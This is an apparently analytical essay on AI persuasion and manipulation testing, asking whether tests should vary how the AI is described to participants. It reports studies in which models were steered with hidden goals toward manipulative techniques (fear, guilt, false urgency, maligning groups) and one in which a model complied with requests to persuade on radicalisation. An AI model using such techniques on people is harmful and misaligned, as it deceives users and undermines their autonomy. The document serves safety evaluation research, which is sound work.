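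All participants knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive information, so the difference was not simply between people who knew about the persuasion and people who did not. "Overt" refers to how directly the second chatbot argued, not to any notice about its purpose. People changed their minds even though they recognised that it was trying to persuade them. They rated it 1.55 standard deviations higher for trying to persuade them than a control group rated a chatbot that discussed autumn. A warning might have reduced the effect, but the experiment did not include one.

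Hiding an AI's purpose can also limit how forcefully it argues. When Salvi and colleagues told their shopping chatbot to conceal its intent, the share of people who chose a sponsored book fell from 61 to 41 per cent. Velez and colleagues limited their chatbot to one mention of basic income in a relevant session and removed closing paragraphs that seemed forced. Even so, users found the covert version slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it, although they said they trusted it about as much.

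## What are people told about the AI in current persuasion and manipulation tests?

Researchers who test AI persuasion and manipulation tell participants very different things about the AI. Some introduce it as a product under development, some don't say whether participants are talking to an AI, and some say the AI will try to persuade them. Most give everyone in a test the same description, so they can't show how much the description affects their results.

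### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people: 3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. They ran nine experiments, covering public policy, finance and health separately in each country.

Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging at least five messages with the model or reading the slanted information cards. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as turning someone against a national minimum wage. With "explicit steering", they also told it to use particular manipulative techniques. With "non-explicit steering", they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

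The researchers counted two kinds of change in belief. People who began on the opposite side from the model or cards counted as flipping if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. People who began neutral or on the same side counted as strengthening their view if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, so someone who started at 60 had to reach 80.

The tests of behaviour varied by subject. In the policy experiments, people could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus to a campaign group. In finance, they could ask to see a financial adviser and invest a bonus in the strategy they had chosen. In health, they could ask to see a health adviser and spend part of a bonus on a trial of a food supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

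The study reports its results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. In finance, 327 people flipped after talking to the explicitly steered model and 175 did not. Among those who read the cards, 153 flipped and 282 did not:

(327 / 175) / (153 / 282) = 3.44

A ratio of 1 would mean that the model did no better than the cards. The ratio of 3.44 reflects a rise from 35 to 65 per cent in the share of people who flipped, so they were a little less than twice as likely to flip, not 3.44 times as likely.

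In the table below, the first figure in each cell is for explicit steering and the second for non-explicit steering. Ratios in brackets could be due to chance.

| Outcome, compared with the cards | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened their view | 1.46, 1.39 | 4.76, 3.53 | (1.04), 0.73 |
| Flipped their view | 2.10, 1.83 | 3.44, 3.05 | 1.42, (0.79) |
| Signed the petition or asked for an adviser | 1.34, 1.25 | (1.20), (1.16) | (1.07), (1.05) |
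| Committed money | (1.25), (1.25) | 1.52, 1.38 | (1.16), (1.02) |

The model's advantage over the cards was largest in finance and smallest in health, where the version with non-explicit steering strengthened fewer people's views than the cards did.

This ranking depends heavily on the results for the cards. Among people who talked to the explicitly steered model, 59 per cent strengthened their view in health, 56 per cent in policy and 49 per cent in finance. Among people who read the cards, the shares were 58, 47 and 17 per cent. The odds ratio of 4.76 in finance therefore reflects the cards' weak effect there more than an unusually persuasive model. For flipped views, however, the model's rate was highest in finance, at 65 per cent, compared with 55 per cent in health and about 49 per cent in policy.

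The money tests are hard to compare too. Investing the bonus gave people a chance to double it, and 52 per cent of those who had read the cards invested. Donating or buying a supplement meant giving money up, and only 12 per cent of card readers donated and 10 per cent bought the supplement.

Akbulut and colleagues also found that participants in India changed their views or committed money at different rates from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Because these comparisons pool people who talked to the model with people who read the cards, they don't show that the AI had more influence in one country than in another.

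### More manipulation without more success

To measure propensity, the researchers had a language model check every response in the policy experiments for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. The model detected at least one technique in 30.3 per cent of responses with explicit steering and 8.8 per cent of those with non-explicit steering.

The explicitly steered model used these techniques more than three times as often, but this made no detectable difference to any of the four policy outcomes. About 49 per cent of people flipped their opinion with explicit steering and 46 per cent with non-explicit steering, and 15 per cent of each group donated. A developer who counted only manipulative responses would have judged the explicitly steered model much more dangerous, even though opinions and donations differed little between the groups.

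Explicit steering had a clearly greater effect than non-explicit steering in three of the 12 comparisons across the three subjects, one in finance and two in health. The researchers had validated their automated judge only on policy conversations, so they did not measure propensity in finance or health. It is therefore unknown how much more manipulative explicit steering made the model in health, where the instructions had the most effect.

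The judge was also less accurate on borderline cases. Its accuracy was 95 per cent on clear examples labelled by experts, but 57 per cent on a harder set labelled by other people. Errors like these could hide a weak link between manipulation and its success.

People were more likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information, and less likely where it appealed to fear or guilt. The model may have used fear and guilt when someone was already resisting, so this does not prove that such appeals backfire.

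Akbulut and colleagues also ran conversations between the model and simulated participants. The model used manipulative techniques in 64.5 per cent of responses with explicit steering and 22.3 per cent without it. Both rates were more than twice those with real people. They think the rates were higher because simulated participants interact differently, which is a reason for caution about tests that use no humans.

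### Testing a product or learning about a policy

The researchers told participants in the finance experiments that they were beta-testing an AI-driven investment platform, and those in the health experiments that they were beta-testing an AI-powered health platform. Participants in the policy experiments were there to learn more about a topic of national interest, and those in the AI groups did so by talking to a model.

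These introductions suggest different framed roles. People may expect an investment platform to advise them, whereas a model that helps them learn about a policy sounds more like a curator. Someone testing a product might feel obliged to use it, or expect it to have faults.

The researchers also changed the stated source of the cards, presenting them as summaries of search results in the policy experiments, analysts' opinions in finance and reviews from focus groups in health. The policy questions were real, and people might have read about them, but the funds and supplements were invented, so participants knew only what the study told them. The subject, introduction, comparator and people's prior knowledge therefore all differed between the experiments.

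The finance and health tests both used the platform introduction, so it cannot by itself explain why the model did so much better against the cards in finance than in health. It could have contributed to the differences between policy and these two subjects. It could also have affected people differently in finance and health, for example if they welcome an AI product that handles money but distrust one that recommends supplements.

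The introduction alone also can't explain the gap between the model and the cards within a subject, since the card readers took part in the same supposed beta test. But it could have made that gap larger or smaller, because only the people who talked to the model received advice from an AI.

Akbulut and colleagues suggest several reasons why results differed between topics. Conversation may have helped people understand the technical details of investing, and Gemini's safeguards may have made it less engaging on health. Focus-group reviews may also have appealed to people more than analysts' opinions did, which would be a framing effect in the comparison condition. They do not discuss whether the way the AI was introduced had a similar effect. They conclude that developers should test a model in each high-stakes area where people are likely to use it.

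Participants rated, on a five-point scale, how much they agreed that the chatbot's main priority was helping them make the best decision. The average was 3.8 in finance, about 3.6 in policy and about 2.9 in health. Many people apparently did not suspect that the model had another goal. They gave these ratings after the conversation, so the ratings reflect what the model wrote as well as how the researchers had described it.

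### Persuaders whose identity is hidden

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did not tell people whether they were talking to a human or an AI. Across four experiments, 6,923 people held text conversations about a British policy or about donating to the charity Save the Children. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, supported the research.

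The researchers compared several AI models with human persuaders, and measured both against an unrelated chat with an AI. On policy, the AI shifted people's views more than any group of humans did. On a 100-point scale, it led ordinary online participants by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6, and elite competitive debaters by 4.6. In the charity experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p.

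Five to ten months later, among the people who answered a follow-up survey, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 could be due to chance.

The study hid the persuader's identity, so neither humans nor AI had the advantage of a favourable label. This makes it a good test of what each does in a conversation. But people could still guess which one they were talking to, because the AI replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The researchers did not ask people whether they thought their partner was an AI, because most took part in several conversations and the question might have affected the later ones.

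These guesses make one of the study's results harder to interpret. Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI models write at about the debaters' speed and length. The average number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI's lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. The researchers conclude that the AI's advantage came mostly from supplying more information. But participants also rated the slower AI as 7.5 points more human-like, so the limits changed how they saw the persuader as well as how many claims it made. The loss of information is still the more likely explanation, because the change in impression could explain the result only if people were less persuaded by a partner who seemed more human.

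The study's AI models relied on providing information, the strategy that had worked best in an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers. That experiment had nearly 77,000 participants in the UK, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*.

A test that hides the AI's identity resembles a covert influence campaign on social media more than a company's chatbot, which people usually know is an AI. Gallegos and colleagues' experiment suggests that an AI label would have made little difference to the effect of written messages, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test a label in conversation.

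### What other tests tell people

Other researchers also withhold the persuader's identity. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), people chose between policies after talking to either a human or OpenAI's o3 model, and learned which only after the experiment.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) called every persuader "an advisor", so people were told its role but not whether it was a human or a language model. People were not assigned to the human and AI groups fully at random, because 66 of the 141 who had an AI advisor were supposed to have a human one but found no partner within three minutes.

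*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) told participants in advance that they would have a persuasive dialogue with an AI system. Orchinik and Rand's warnings about AI persuasion reduced its effect by almost half on average, so people who receive this kind of notice may be harder to persuade than people in a test that hides the AI's purpose.

| Test | What people heard about the AI | Comparator | Outcome | Did the AI's framed role vary? |
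|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues, policy | A model to talk to while learning about a topic | Cards presented as summaries of search results | Belief, petition, donation | No |
| Akbulut and colleagues, finance | Part of a beta test of an AI-driven investment platform | Cards presented as analysts' opinions | Choice of funds, request for an adviser, investment of a bonus | Not within finance |
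| Akbulut and colleagues, health | Part of a beta test of an AI-powered health platform | Cards presented as focus-group reviews | Choice of supplement, request for an adviser, paid trial | Not within health |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Not whether their partner was a human or an AI | Ordinary and expert human persuaders, and an unrelated AI chat | Attitude to a policy, or donation | No |
| *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* | Not whether their partner was a human or an AI, until afterwards | Human persuaders | Choice between policies | No |
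| *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* | "An advisor", with no mention of whether it was human | Human persuaders, also called "an advisor" | Answers to the questions under discussion | No |
| *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* | An AI system that would hold a persuasive dialogue | Other AI persuaders | Repeated reports of belief | No |
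| *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* | An AI label, with or without the instructions to persuade | The same chatbot with different disclosures | Attitude to a British policy | No, but its disclosed purpose did |

These tests are not a systematic sample, so others may vary the AI's role. Among them, only *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* deliberately varied what people were told about the AI, and it varied the AI's stated purpose. In that experiment, 95.7 per cent of the chatbot's claims met the researchers' standard of accuracy, so the disclosure weakened persuasion that was based mostly on accurate information.

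### Instructions to the model and descriptions for people

In papers on manipulation, "framing" can also mean instructions to the model that no human participant sees. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six language models across 13,590 simulated scenarios, varying a line in the models' instructions that ranged from forbidding manipulation to permitting it.

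Suppose a shop uses an AI to sell laptops. Telling the AI that it may mislead customers is framing in Zaman and colleagues' sense, and it may change what the AI writes. Telling customers that the AI is "your personal shopping adviser" gives it a framed role without changing what it writes. Akbulut and colleagues also framed the model, through explicit and non-explicit steering, although they tested the effect on people.

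Zaman and colleagues measured how readily models manipulate. Instructions affected this most in a game where agents share a common pool of money, and much less in a sales task, where the models' honesty depended mainly on how good the product was. A model that ranked high for manipulation in one task did not reliably rank high in another, and the average correlation between rankings was 0.055. The most manipulative model in debates was the least manipulative in sales. These results are good evidence that one task is not enough to measure a model's propensity to manipulate, but they don't show how a person responds to an AI called an adviser or a teammate.

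Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing the framing that people see in *When LLMs Manipulate*, but their results need cautious interpretation. They gave 120 people 12 tasks with responses from an AI. Some responses invoked the authority of experts or officials, while others used urgency, social pressure or moral appeals. On an index of "behavioural vulnerability" from 0 to 1, responses that invoked authority scored 0.58 and neutral ones scored 0.22.

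The researchers rewrote the responses to add authority, so people may have reacted to the wording, to the claimed expertise or to both. The index combines compliance, trust and emotion, but the paper does not give their weights, so readers cannot tell from a score of 0.58 how often people followed the advice.

Some of the statistics are inconsistent too. The paper gives two correlations, 0.71 and 0.90, between the strength of the manipulation and the index. It also reports that the type of framing explained 41 per cent of the relevant variation (a partial eta squared of 0.41). The accompanying test result, F(4, 476) = 28.41, implies a much smaller figure:

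(28.41 × 4) / (28.41 × 4 + 476) = 0.19

The study gives reason to test authoritative wording, but its numbers are not a reliable estimate of the effect's size.

### Safety frameworks and EU rules

Google DeepMind introduced a formal threshold for manipulation in September 2025, and its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still calls the threshold exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably be expected to add to harm on a severe scale. The threshold does not quantify "substantially" or specify how a test should describe the AI to participants.

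Under the framework, the company assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, except for some low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. Tests give an early warning if a model is nearing the threshold. The company can release a model that reaches the threshold only if it judges that safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level and supports that judgment with a written safety case.

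Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than material without generative AI, but not significantly more effective than earlier models, and that it did not reach the level that triggers a warning. Akbulut and colleagues' paper explains and extends the methods behind this result.

Google DeepMind's framework focuses on harmful outcomes, so a model can stay below the threshold and still readily attempt manipulation. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2026) tested whether models would try to persuade on harmful subjects such as radicalisation. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost always refused, but Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request. The study measured attempts rather than success, so this result does not contradict Google DeepMind's finding.

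EU law also emphasises outcomes. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It does not set out a procedure for testing models. Akbulut and colleagues say the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice likewise defines harmful manipulation mainly by its results.

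Researchers can't ethically cause significant harm to find out whether a model can cause it. Akbulut and colleagues therefore used small stakes, such as a bonus of a few pounds, and counted manipulative techniques as a separate kind of harm. A company that relies on such a test has to judge how far a result from a small bonus applies to decisions about savings or medical treatment.

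## Must a persuasion or manipulation test vary the AI's role to be valid?

A test needs to vary the AI's framed role only if its conclusion is meant to cover more than one role. Suppose a bank plans to introduce a chatbot to customers as "your savings adviser" and tests it under that name. The result can be valid for the bank's purpose even though the bank tried no other name. But the company that built the underlying model could not use the result to show that the model has little influence over people in general.

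*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) judges each AI safety test by starting from the claim the test is meant to support. It uses a framework by Salaudeen and colleagues with three main questions: whether the test measures what it is supposed to measure, whether it covers all the relevant aspects, and whether its findings carry over to other settings. The last question, known as external validity, arises when people encounter an AI in a role in daily life that the test did not include.

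*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for experiments on how AI affects people, similarly treats a single study as evidence about one combination of people, task, setting and AI system, not about AI in general.

### Four parts of a model's influence

The influence of model m in role f, such as the number of points by which people's opinions move, is the sum of four parts:

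I(m, f) = μ + a(m) + b(f) + c(m, f)

Here μ is the average influence over all models and roles. The model effect, a(m), is how far model m lies above or below that average across all roles. The role effect, b(f), is how far role f raises or lowers influence across all models. The interaction, c(m, f), is whatever remains. It can arise, for example, because the role of teammate suits a chatty model better than a formal one.

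This way of splitting up a score comes from generalizability theory. *Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2025), a teaching module that first appeared in 1992, explains the theory with an imaginary writing exam. A strict marker lowers every student's score, which doesn't change the ranking but may push some students below the pass mark. A marker who likes one student's style more than other markers do can change the ranking. In a persuasion test, the models correspond to the students and the roles to the markers.

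When researchers compare models A and B in the same role, the average and the role effect cancel out:

I(A, f) − I(B, f) = [a(A) − a(B)] + [c(A, f) − c(B, f)]

The ranking can therefore depend on the role only through the interaction. Comparing I(m, f) with a fixed danger threshold uses its full value, so the role effect matters too.

The numbers in this example are invented. Two models each persuade people as an "adviser" and as a "teammate", and a regulator considers a shift of more than 12 points dangerous.

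| | Adviser | Teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking survives: model A | 10 | 14 |
| Ranking survives: model B | 6 | 10 |
| Ranking reverses: model A | 10 | 10 |
| Ranking reverses: model B | 6 | 14 |

In the top two rows, the teammate role adds 4 points to both models' scores. A scores 4 points higher than the other model in either role, so model and role do not interact. But A passes the regulator's test as an adviser and fails it as a teammate. Its teammate score is 14, which is the average of 10 plus 2 for the model and 2 for the role.

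In the bottom two rows, the average role effect is the same size, but only B's influence increases. A leads by 4 points as an adviser and trails by 4 as a teammate, so the models have equal influence when averaged over both roles. B's 14 points as a teammate are the average of 10, plus 2 for the role and 2 for the interaction between model and role.

A company that tested both models only as advisers would get 10 and 6 in either case and conclude that B is safer. That conclusion would be wrong if the bottom rows are true and B will work as a teammate. Testing a million people instead of a thousand would make those numbers more precise but wouldn't show which case is true.

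Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured a similar problem in benchmarks where one language model grades the answers of others. If judges disagree about which systems are better, adding judges can remove the disagreement, but giving a single judge more questions can't. This disagreement limits how reliable a single judge's scores can be, where a reliability of 1 means that score differences reflect only real differences between systems. On MT-Bench, a set of questions for testing chatbots, the limit with unlimited questions was 0.60 for one judge drawn from all nine and 0.80 for one drawn from only the six current judges.

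Applied to roles, the same formula gives:

ceiling = variance between models / (variance between models + interaction variance / number of roles)

If the variance between models were 4 and the interaction variance 1, the ceiling would be 0.80 with one role and 0.89 with two. Nobody has measured these variances for framed roles. Anand's results also show that an interaction can be tiny, since the ceiling rose to 0.99 when judges picked the better of two answers instead of scoring each separately.

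An interaction can also leave the ranking unchanged. If the teammate role multiplied every model's influence by 1.5, A would rise from 10 to 15 and B from 6 to 9. A's lead would grow from 4 points to 6, which counts as an interaction on this scale, but A would still be ahead. The ranking reverses only if the lead shrinks by more than its original size, so a reversal is most likely when two models are close.

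### Which conclusions depend on the role?

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a guide to using language models as graders, makes the same distinction between relative and absolute uses of a score. Ranking needs only relative reliability. Cut-off scores, comparisons with human averages and comparisons between studies with different prompts need absolute reliability, which is harder to achieve. In Brennan's imaginary exam, with three essay topics and two markers, reliability is 0.74 for ranking students and 0.68 for judging their actual scores.

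AI companies often compare a new model with one they tested months earlier. If the earlier participants were introduced to "an AI model" and the later ones to "your AI adviser", the effect of the role no longer cancels out, and a company could mistake a change of wording for a change in the model. Companies can avoid this without extra work by keeping the wording the same between releases.

Predicting harm in use also requires knowing how often people encounter the persuasion. In Velez and colleagues' field experiment, the covert chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations. After five weeks, a third of its users had seen the subject mentioned. The researchers then added suggested topics and an economic news story to the platform, and the share of users who had seen it mentioned rose to 60 per cent by the end. They conclude that survey experiments probably overstate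 the danger to democracy, and that future tests should measure how often persuasive content reaches people.

A role could change how often people raise a subject as well as how far their views move. Suppose 20 per cent of people discuss politics with an "assistant" and move 4 points, while 10 per cent discuss it with a "political adviser" and move 5. The adviser is more persuasive per conversation, but the average shift across all users is 0.5 points, compared with 0.8 for the assistant. A test that assigns everyone a political conversation would rank the adviser as more influential, even though the assistant has the larger effect across all users.

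Comparing AI with humans brings in a second description:

AI's lead = I(m, f) − H(h)

The influence of human persuaders, like that of an AI, can depend on how they are described to participants. Hou and Jung reversed which of the two had more influence by changing both descriptions. Hackenburg and colleagues hid their persuaders' identities, so neither the humans nor the AI had a label. Across their first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect above that of the AI working at full speed, so the AI's lead did not come from a few weak humans lowering the average. But canvassers who could introduce themselves as local volunteers, or debaters who could mention their titles, might have done better.

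| Conclusion | What could make it wrong | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model A has more influence than model B as an adviser | No role problem, if both were advisers | One role, with the same wording for both |
| Model A has more influence than model B in general | The interaction | Both models in several roles |
| The model is below a danger threshold | The role effect and the interaction | The most influential plausible role |
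| The model will do little harm in use | The role effect, the interaction and how often people meet the persuasion | The role it will have, in ordinary use |
| AI has more influence than humans | The role effect, the interaction and the description of the humans | Several descriptions of both |

The top row shows why testing a single role is sometimes right. Brennan points out that investigators choose the range of conditions they want to generalise to. If a company will only call its model an adviser, how well that role suits the model is part of what the company wants to know, not an error to average away.

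### How many people would it take?

Testing for an interaction can require several times as many participants as comparing two models in one role. Suppose researchers want to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two models, with n people talking to each. If scores have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference is √(1/n + 1/n) = √(2/n).

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the researchers need it to be 2.8 standard errors from zero. The estimate must exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant, and the other 0.84 ensures that it does so four times in five. This gives:

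0.2 = 2.8 × √(2/n), so n = 2 × 2.8² / 0.2² ≈ 390

That is about 390 people for each model, or 785 in all.

An interaction is a difference between two differences. The researchers have to measure A's lead over B among people who meet an adviser, measure it again among people who meet a teammate, and subtract. Four averages now contribute error, so the standard error is √(4/n):

n = 4 × 2.8² / 0.2² ≈ 785

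The study needs about 785 people in each of four groups, or 3,140 in all, to detect an interaction of 0.2. Detecting an interaction half that size, 0.1, takes four times as many people, or about 12,600.

| What happens to A's lead of 0.2 in the other role | Interaction | People in each group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers test only one role | – | 390 | 785 |
| It disappears | 0.2 | 785 | 3,140 |
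| It falls to 0.1 | 0.1 | 3,140 | 12,600 |
| It becomes a lead of 0.2 for B | 0.4 | 195 | 785 |

*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, derives the factor of 16 between the first and third rows. That factor depends on a guess that the interaction is half the size of the main effect. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* likewise bases its recommendations on the shape of the interaction, and distinguishes 12 types.

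The reversal that would most damage a ranking therefore takes the fewest people to detect. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, estimates that testing for a reversal may take only 30 to 50 per cent more people per group than the original study. By the formula above, that would be enough if B's lead in the new role were about a fifth of A's lead in the old one. However, a clear interaction shows only that the lead changed. To show that B is ahead in the new role, researchers need about 390 people in each group there too, which brings the total to about 1,570.

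Adding a role without enlarging the groups is risky. Data Colada calculates that if a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect in one role, adding a second role with groups of the same size gives only a 51 per cent chance of detecting that the effect disappears there. If the interaction is half the size of the main effect and the total number of participants stays the same, the chance of detecting it is about 10 per cent, and studies that did detect it would overstate its size more than threefold on average. A small experiment that reports a large change between two roles is therefore weak evidence that the role matters. So is an experiment that finds a statistically significant effect in one role but not in the other, without testing the difference between them.

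Other choices also change how many participants a study needs. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, which would raise the required total for an interaction of 0.2 from 3,140 to about 5,300. Participants who miss or disbelieve the label can also shrink the measured effect. If they shrink it to two-thirds of its true size, as they might have in Wiles and colleagues' experiment, the study needs 2.25 times as many people.

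Recording people's opinions beforehand reduces the sample size a test needs. If first and final opinions have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first removes about half of the variance in the second, and the total sample needed falls from 3,140 to about 1,600.

A large company could recruit this many people. Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101, which would have been more than enough to detect an interaction of 0.2 in a single experiment with two models and two roles. But they split the participants across nine experiments with three groups each, an average of about 370 people per group. Adding a second role to every experiment would have roughly doubled the number of AI groups.

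Some researchers reject this kind of calculation. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that studies of how AI changes people's abilities should aim to describe in detail what participants do, because regulators don't need a single yes-or-no answer. This makes sense for laboratory work, where each volunteer is expensive. It is less convincing for online persuasion tests, where researchers can recruit thousands of people. A company deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold also does need a yes-or-no answer. Watching and interviewing a few dozen people could still help researchers choose which roles to test.

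### The case for varying the role

Other changes of context alter the results of influence studies. Hou and Jung showed that the way an AI and a human are described can reverse which one has more influence. Akbulut and colleagues' results differed between topics and countries. In the health and policy experiments, for example, participants in India were more likely to take action but less likely to strengthen their beliefs. It would therefore be odd to assume that the AI's role never matters.

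This is still an argument by analogy, because there is no direct evidence that roles change the ranking of models. Hou and Jung did not compare two AI models, Akbulut and colleagues tested only one, and none of the persuasion tests in the previous section tested two models in two roles each.

The closest evidence is from Zaman and colleagues, who found almost no relationship between how models ranked for manipulation in one task and how they ranked in another. Four of the ten pairs of tasks had negative correlations, and none had a correlation above 0.55. With only six models, two unrelated rankings will often have a correlation as far from zero as 0.45, so the individual figures mean little. But if models had a stable tendency to manipulate, their rankings should have agreed in more of the pairs. The tasks differed in far more than the label given to the AI, though, and most of the participants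 were other models.

Role and model may also interact outside the laboratory, because a company that calls its model a teammate in the interface will usually tell the model so as well, and different models may respond to that instruction differently. One might become more deferential and another more familiar. A label-only experiment deliberately excludes these responses, so a test meant to predict harm should give both the model and the participant the descriptions they would have in use.

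### The case against

The best evidence against varying the role is that many labels seem to have very little effect. Gallegos and colleagues found that an AI label barely changed the effect of political messages, and Wiles and colleagues found that the "AI employee" label had no average effect on checking. If most roles are interchangeable, testing several of them wastes money that could pay for testing more topics or countries.

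A small role effect can be ignored unless the model scores close to the threshold. Suppose earlier experiments rule out role effects of more than 2 points, and the threshold is 12. A model that scores 6 as an adviser would then stay below the threshold in any role, and more tests would add little, but a model that scores 11 could exceed it in another role. The evidence so far doesn't establish such a limit, because Gallegos and colleagues tested labels on written messages, not roles in conversation. A group can also react strongly even when the average effect is zero, as managers with AI agents on their organisational charts may have done.

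Some participants may not believe the label, but this does not always invalidate the test. If a third of a company's customers will ignore the words "your AI teammate", a test in which a third of participants ignore them still estimates the label's average effect on customers. Disbelief is a problem when it is more or less common in the laboratory than in real use. Someone who has just met a "teammate" on a survey website has little reason to treat it as one, whereas an employee who has worked with it for months might.

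There is also a good argument for using only one role in a safety test, provided it is the most influential plausible role. If a model stays below the danger threshold in that role, it will stay below it in every other role. The company then doesn't need to estimate the interaction or measure the weaker roles, so it needs about 785 people to compare the model with other material, instead of 3,140.

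The logic is sound for a threshold, but someone must first find the most influential role. Comparing five roles with each other takes ten comparisons, and a standard correction for that many lowers the significance level to 0.005. Detecting differences of 0.2 would then take about 665 people per role, or 3,330 in all. The top role will rank first partly by luck, so the company should test the model in that role again with new participants. It can save some of this expense by not trying to distinguish between roles that are nearly equal, since any of them would do.

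A company that uses one model to search for a test role may also pick the wrong role for the next model. In the invented example where the ranking reverses, A has the same influence as an adviser and as a teammate, so a company that searched with A might go on testing later models as advisers. It would then record 6 points of influence for B and miss the 14 points B has as a teammate.

The most influential role may also depend on the outcome being measured. An "expert" might change more opinions, while a "teammate" might lead people to miss more errors. The plausible roles depend on the threat. If a company is worried about its own products, they are the roles that it and its customers would give the AI. If it is worried about criminals, they include any role a criminal would choose, such as a human doctor or a relative in trouble.

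Testing only the strongest role can't support a ranking or a forecast of typical harm either. A model that shifts people's judgments by 14 points as a teammate may do little harm if almost everyone uses it as a search tool.

### A minimum protocol

A reasonable compromise is to test the model in the role it will have and in one other role chosen for its likely influence. Before testing, the company would write down the conclusion it intends to draw, since that determines what else the test needs.

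The test should then report the exact words participants saw, including the introduction, the name on the screen and the description of any human or written comparison, which takes little effort. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) reviews 52 studies of how to evaluate AI and finds that their recommendations address poor disclosure more than poor execution. *Principles and Guidelines* adds that existing reporting standards give no guidance on documenting users' instructions or how autonomous the AI was.

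*Principles and Guidelines* also offers a template for stating a result together with its limits. With the AI's role added, a statement of the result from Akbulut and colleagues' finance experiments would read something like this: among online participants in three countries who initially disagreed with the model, talking to Gemini 3 Pro as part of a supposed test of an AI investment platform made people more likely to change sides than reading cards presented as analysts' opinions. The size of the effect and its confidence interval would follow. This wording makes clear that the result does not cover a model introduced as a teammate.

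The developer of a general-purpose model can't know every role that its customers will invent. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) suggests that the developer supply evidence about the model's abilities and limits, and that whoever deploys the model justify applying that evidence in their own setting. The proposal also covers claims that an interface conveys but no document states. A firm that renames a chatbot "your expert adviser" would therefore need evidence for what the name implies.

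For the additional role, the company could start with descriptions that have raised influence elsewhere, such as those that suggest expertise. Nobody knows whether these descriptions increase current models' influence the most, so the report should call the role "high-influence" rather than "most influential".

The framing check should come after the main outcome is measured, because asking people who they are talking to may make them suspicious. Researchers should keep participants who fail the check in the main analysis, as Wiles and colleagues did. *Principles and Guidelines* likewise recommends keeping people who don't use an AI tool as instructed in the main analysis, and adding a separate estimate for those who do.

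Finally, the test should measure what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and submitted their name and email address. Conversations with the AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

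The versions of the AI that changed the most opinions were not the ones that collected the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. With so few combinations, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, but a strong positive link is unlikely. In the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others. Similarly, the role that most changes people's opinions may not be the one that most changes their actions.

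This protocol needs three groups for one model: the intended role, the high-influence role and a comparison group. With 390 people in each group, or about 1,170 in all, the test would estimate the model's influence in each role to within about 0.14 standard deviations. The test would be too small to detect most interactions, and the report should disclose this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, requires the same disclosure for small human studies.

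To make a threshold decision, the company can check whether the upper end of the confidence interval lies below the threshold in each role, without having to detect a difference between the roles. If the model passes as an adviser but not as a teammate, the company could still release it as an adviser, but a customer who wants to call it a teammate would need new evidence.
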